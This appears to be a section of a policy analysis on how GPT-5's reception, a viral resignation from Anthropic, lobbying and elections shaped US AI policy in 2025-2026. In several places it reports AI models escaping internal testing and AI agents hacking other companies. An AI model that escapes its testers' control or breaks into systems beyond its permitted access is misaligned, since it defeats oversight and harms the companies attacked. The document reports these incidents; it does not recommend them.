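Outside the White House, the evidence is mostly anecdotal. Dave Kasten, an AI safety advocate, wrote that "tons of people who barely use AI" had asked him what would happen now that GPT-5 was a failure. Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, was getting similar questions from policymakers. Heikkilä, Bradshaw and colleagues (2025) reported in the Financial Times article *Is AI hitting a wall?* that suspicions of a slowdown were starting to influence American trade and technology policy. They cited unnamed analysts who said Washington no longer considered AGI a risk. They also quoted Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, who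 thought the government's wish to spread American AI abroad was "likely due to" its doubts about a sudden leap in ability.

These accounts show that many people in Washington had heard that GPT-5 was a flop, but none names an official who changed a decision because of it. Kasten and Leicht also wanted officials to take advanced AI seriously, so they were likely to notice and repeat signs that officials were not doing so.

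Mowshowitz, in *GPT-5*, suggests the idea that AI had stalled was very convenient for those who saw the AI race as a contest for market share. Nvidia is the obvious example, because the case for keeping its chips out of China is weaker if AI is an ordinary product.

AI companies may have gained too. Sam Altman wrote in January that OpenAI knew how to build AGI, but by that summer he called AGI "not a super-useful term" (Goldman, 2025, *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley's latest vibe shift*). Max Tegmark, whose Future of Life Institute campaigns for stricter rules, accused him of trying to avoid regulation. But OpenAI had also just disappointed its customers, which gave it a simpler reason to lower their expectations.

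The policy most often linked to GPT-5 is Trump's decision to let Nvidia sell its H20 chips to China. Nvidia announced in mid-July, three weeks before the launch, that the government would grant the licences, although the Financial Times and Obsolete both describe the decision as coming soon after Sacks's post. A deal in August then gave the government 15% of the revenue. As Mowshowitz points out, the agreement to supply chips to the United Arab Emirates also predated GPT-5, and the same officials had been talking about market share for months.

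AI safety bills did surprisingly well that autumn. On September 29, less than eight weeks after the launch, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, which makes the largest AI developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents. He had vetoed a stricter bill exactly a year earlier, two weeks after OpenAI released its impressive o1 model. The same week he signed SB 53, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill to make developers test advanced AI for catastrophic risks. In December, New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, which is similar to California's law.

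Appointments and candidacies don't suggest a retreat either. A week after the launch, Transformer reported that Jade Leung, the chief technology officer of the UK AI Security Institute, had become the prime minister's AI adviser. She kept her job at the institute. That autumn, two state legislators known for AI safety bills, Scott Wiener in California and Alex Bores in New York, announced campaigns for Congress, according to Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun*. The European Commission did propose in November to delay some of its AI rules, but companies and governments had been pressing for a delay since well before August.

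GPT-5 therefore changed how officials talked, but it is hard to find a bill, budget or appointment that it changed. It could still have prevented some action without leaving a record, for example if a senator dropped a plan for a hearing that August.

Sacks's own views hardly changed as the models improved. In November 2025 he blamed a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" for people's fear of AI (Roytburg, 2025, *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*). In August 2026, after AI agents had hacked into other companies, he was criticising proposals for safety regulation (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'*). If GPT-5 had been his reason for not worrying about advanced AI, he should have reconsidered when much stronger models followed. It seems more likely that he used GPT-5 as a new argument for a position he already held.

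### The surge of autumn 2026

The American government began paying more attention to AI's dangers before the public did. It ordered restrictions on Claude Fable 5 within days of Anthropic releasing the model on June 9, 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #75*. It later lifted them. In July, news broke that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had escaped internal testing and hacked companies, and people across the country protested against data centres, according to *AISN #78*.

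In the second week of September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after four months there and a longer period at OpenAI. He wrote on X that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and accused Anthropic and its competitors of acting irresponsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, agreed in a reply and put the chance of extinction within ten years above 10%.

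Coxon's post had 159 million views within days, according to *The AI safety vibe shift* (Newton, 2026). Seven months earlier, Mrinank Sharma, who had led a safety research team at the same company, had resigned with a letter warning that the world was "in peril". It had about a million views when Red Sky Alliance reported on it. Sharma's letter was much vaguer, which may explain part of the difference, but researchers had been resigning with warnings for years. Fortune (2026) notes that this time two current employees publicly confirmed some of what Coxon said.

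Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, argues that earlier warnings had little effect because people were not yet receptive to them. In Lambert's account, the hacking incidents and OpenAI's solution to a famous problem about fluid flow had changed that by September, so Coxon's warning caused widespread alarm. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #81*, report that the heads of leading AI companies then added to the alarm by calling for a slowdown.

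The surge was only partly a response to new evidence. Coxon's post did not change how dangerous AI was, and the incidents were already public. Anyone who had followed the subject knew that some researchers put the probability of extinction above 10%. But most people who saw the post had not followed the subject, and it was news to them that the developers themselves were afraid. Their concern may have caught up with evidence that had been available for months.

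*Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats, called for urgent action that week. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, promoted a bipartisan bill to require a "kill switch" in every AI system. Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar promised a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican, wanted a special session of Congress. According to The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026), three senators from opposite ends of the debate also backed the same bill.

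Those who controlled the agenda were much calmer. The House had four working days left before the November elections, and Speaker Mike Johnson planned to spend some of them on a narrow bill about data centres. BNN Bloomberg's *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules after Anthropic researchers warn* (2026) reported that Trump said he wasn't worried. One senior Democrat told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong and that people who make such extreme predictions usually lose credibility.

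Other bodies moved faster. By the end of September, the United States and China had begun a dialogue on AI, and by mid-October six AI companies had signed an accord with the White House, according to headlines from the Center for AI Safety (2026). New York's city council was considering a package of AI bills and asked Coxon to testify on October 5, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). Many Democrats in Congress promised to act in 2027. Whether they do will be a good test of Downs's cycle, because by then the costs of regulation will be clearer and the resignation will no longer be in the news.

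### Hype, incidents, elections and lobbying

| Date | Mood about AI | Other events | Policy response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Excited | GPT-4; warnings from leading researchers | Biden's order, Bletchley summit, safety institutes |
| February 2025 | Excited | New American government; DeepSeek | Less emphasis on safety at the Paris summit |
| August to December 2025 | Disappointed | Few | Officials dismiss AGI; two states pass safety laws |
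| September and October 2026 | Excited, then alarmed | Hacking by AI agents; Coxon's resignation; midterm campaign | Many new proposals; talks with China; White House accord |

Hype alone does not explain this record well. Excitement about AI preceded more attention to safety in 2023 and less in early 2025. Hype seems to make politicians care about AI in general, and other factors determine whether they talk about danger or growth.

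Incidents best explain the policy attention in 2026, since they made the subject seem urgent before Coxon wrote anything. They can't explain the attention in 2023, when AI agents could do very little. Elections matter mainly because they decide who sets the agenda. The change of president explains much of what happened in Paris, and the proposals of September 2026 had little chance of passing that year because Republicans controlled the House.

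Lobbying has a more visible effect on the content of bills than on when politicians become interested in AI. Transformer reported that while Newsom was considering SB 53, OpenAI suggested that California treat it as complying with state law because it had signed a European code of practice. Lobbying can also draw attention to the laws it opposes. Leading the Future, a campaign fund, made Bores its top target in the June 2026 primary because of his work on AI regulation. Groups linked to OpenAI and Anthropic spent over $15 million on opposing sides of the race, according to the radio station WYSU (2026).

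Bores lost by a few thousand votes. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, which supports regulation, told Axios (*AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, 2026) that Bores had been polling in single digits before the fund got involved, and that the backlash lifted him. Other things may also have helped him, including the millions that Anthropic's side spent. But the fund didn't keep AI regulation out of the news. The November midterms favoured candidates who supported regulating AI, according to a headline from the Center for AI Safety (2026), which has an interest in that conclusion. Those candidates were also running on many other issues.

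### How a market fall could affect AI policy

In *Bubble Politics*, Leicht argues that a fall in the market would harm AI policy more than AI itself. Share prices follow AI progress only loosely, and some AI investments rest on conflicting expectations. For example, the Gulf states are building data centres to serve the whole world, while other countries are building their own so that they won't need foreign ones. As it becomes clear which investments have failed, share prices could drop sharply even if AI is improving as fast as ever.

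Politics could then make the drop worse. AI companies rely on governments for permits, favourable rules and large orders. If politicians lose enthusiasm, investors have another reason to sell, and falling prices discourage politicians further.

Leicht expects AI progress to survive a crash in AI share prices, because companies have already secured most of the money for the next few years of computing power. Policy experts are more exposed, because they earned their credibility by correctly predicting that AI would advance faster than officials thought, and officials may take a crash as proof that the experts were wrong. Policies that promote AI would also lose support. Rules against catastrophic risks would be easier to dismiss, since they already have few reliable supporters in either party, and populists could push through crude measures against AI. Leicht advises experts to keep quiet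 until interest in AI recovers, because explaining that their predictions were never about share prices would only remind people of those predictions.

The fall in AI shares in November 2026 could test this argument, but the fall began only a month ago, and the midterms took place two days before the Nasdaq's worst day. The argument has also weakened since Leicht made it, soon after GPT-5. Experts can now cite companies that AI agents have hacked, and those hacks remain evidence even if share prices fall. The protests against data centres show that populist opposition can grow without a crash. A crash might even help supporters of regulation, because investors in AI companies, who have paid for much of the campaigning against regulation, would have less to spend.

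Leicht does see one possible benefit in a crash. Officials might stop judging AI by the products on sale. The most serious risks may come from models that companies use only internally. The escapes of July 2026 happened during internal testing, which supports this point.

### Whether warnings of catastrophe are hype

Some critics think officials should ignore most warnings of catastrophe because the warnings are themselves hype. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue in *The AI Con* (2025) that people who expect AI to save the world and people who expect it to end the world both greatly overestimate the technology, which makes its owners seem more important. They say officials who listen to either group neglect the harm AI is already doing, such as when biased systems decide who gets welfare payments.

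Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make a milder argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They think AI is useful and will bring great change, but over decades, as electricity did. They don't rule out disasters, but they object to policies that assume a sudden superintelligence, such as limits on who may build powerful models. They argue that such limits could leave a few companies with dangerous amounts of power, while stronger defences against threats such as hacking would be useful however AI develops. Kapoor told Heikkilä and colleagues that AI companies would not be sending engineers to work inside their customers' businesses if they thought they were close to automating all human work.

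Bender and Hanna's low opinion of the technology now looks wrong, given what AI systems did in mathematics and hacking in 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument has held up better, because businesses have indeed been slow to change how they work. But slow adoption protects people only from dangers that depend on adoption, and when AI agents broke into other companies' systems in 2026, the break-ins didn't depend on those companies having adopted the agents.

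In *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (2025), the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the claim that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. In three experiments with 10,800 people in total, some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, while others read about its present harms or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which still concerned them more. This is good evidence about the public but weaker evidence about legislatures, where time spent on one bill is unavailable for others.

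Critics also distrust AI companies' warnings because such warnings can help the companies. A product that might end the world sounds powerful, and strict rules can keep out smaller competitors. Newton, a journalist whose fiancé works at Anthropic, agrees that such incentives make AI companies flawed messengers, but thinks people should take their warnings seriously.

If a company would issue a warning to attract attention whether the danger was serious or slight, then by Bayes' rule the warning is not evidence of serious danger. But the marketing motive doesn't make the danger less likely either, so someone who gave serious danger a 5% chance before the warning should still give it 5%.

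A warning is better evidence if the person giving it gives up something to make it. Coxon left two months before he would have received any of his Anthropic shares, and told Axios for *Scoop* (2026) that he had nothing to gain from a higher valuation. That shows he was sincere and makes his post hard to dismiss as marketing for the company, but he could still be wrong. In an industry with thousands of researchers, a few will probably resign in alarm even if the danger is slight. Suppose 0.5% of 2,000 researchers would resign if the danger were slight, and 2% if it were serious. We would then expect 10 resignations in the first case and 40 in the second, so the number of resignations is much better evidence of the danger than the number of people who read about one of them.

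Legislators can act without first settling whether AI could cause human extinction. Security experts interviewed in Hall's *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* (2026) argued that the incidents already on record call for tighter oversight rather than panic. Rules based on such incidents would still make sense if Coxon turned out to be wrong, and legislators would have less reason to repeal them when the alarm fades.
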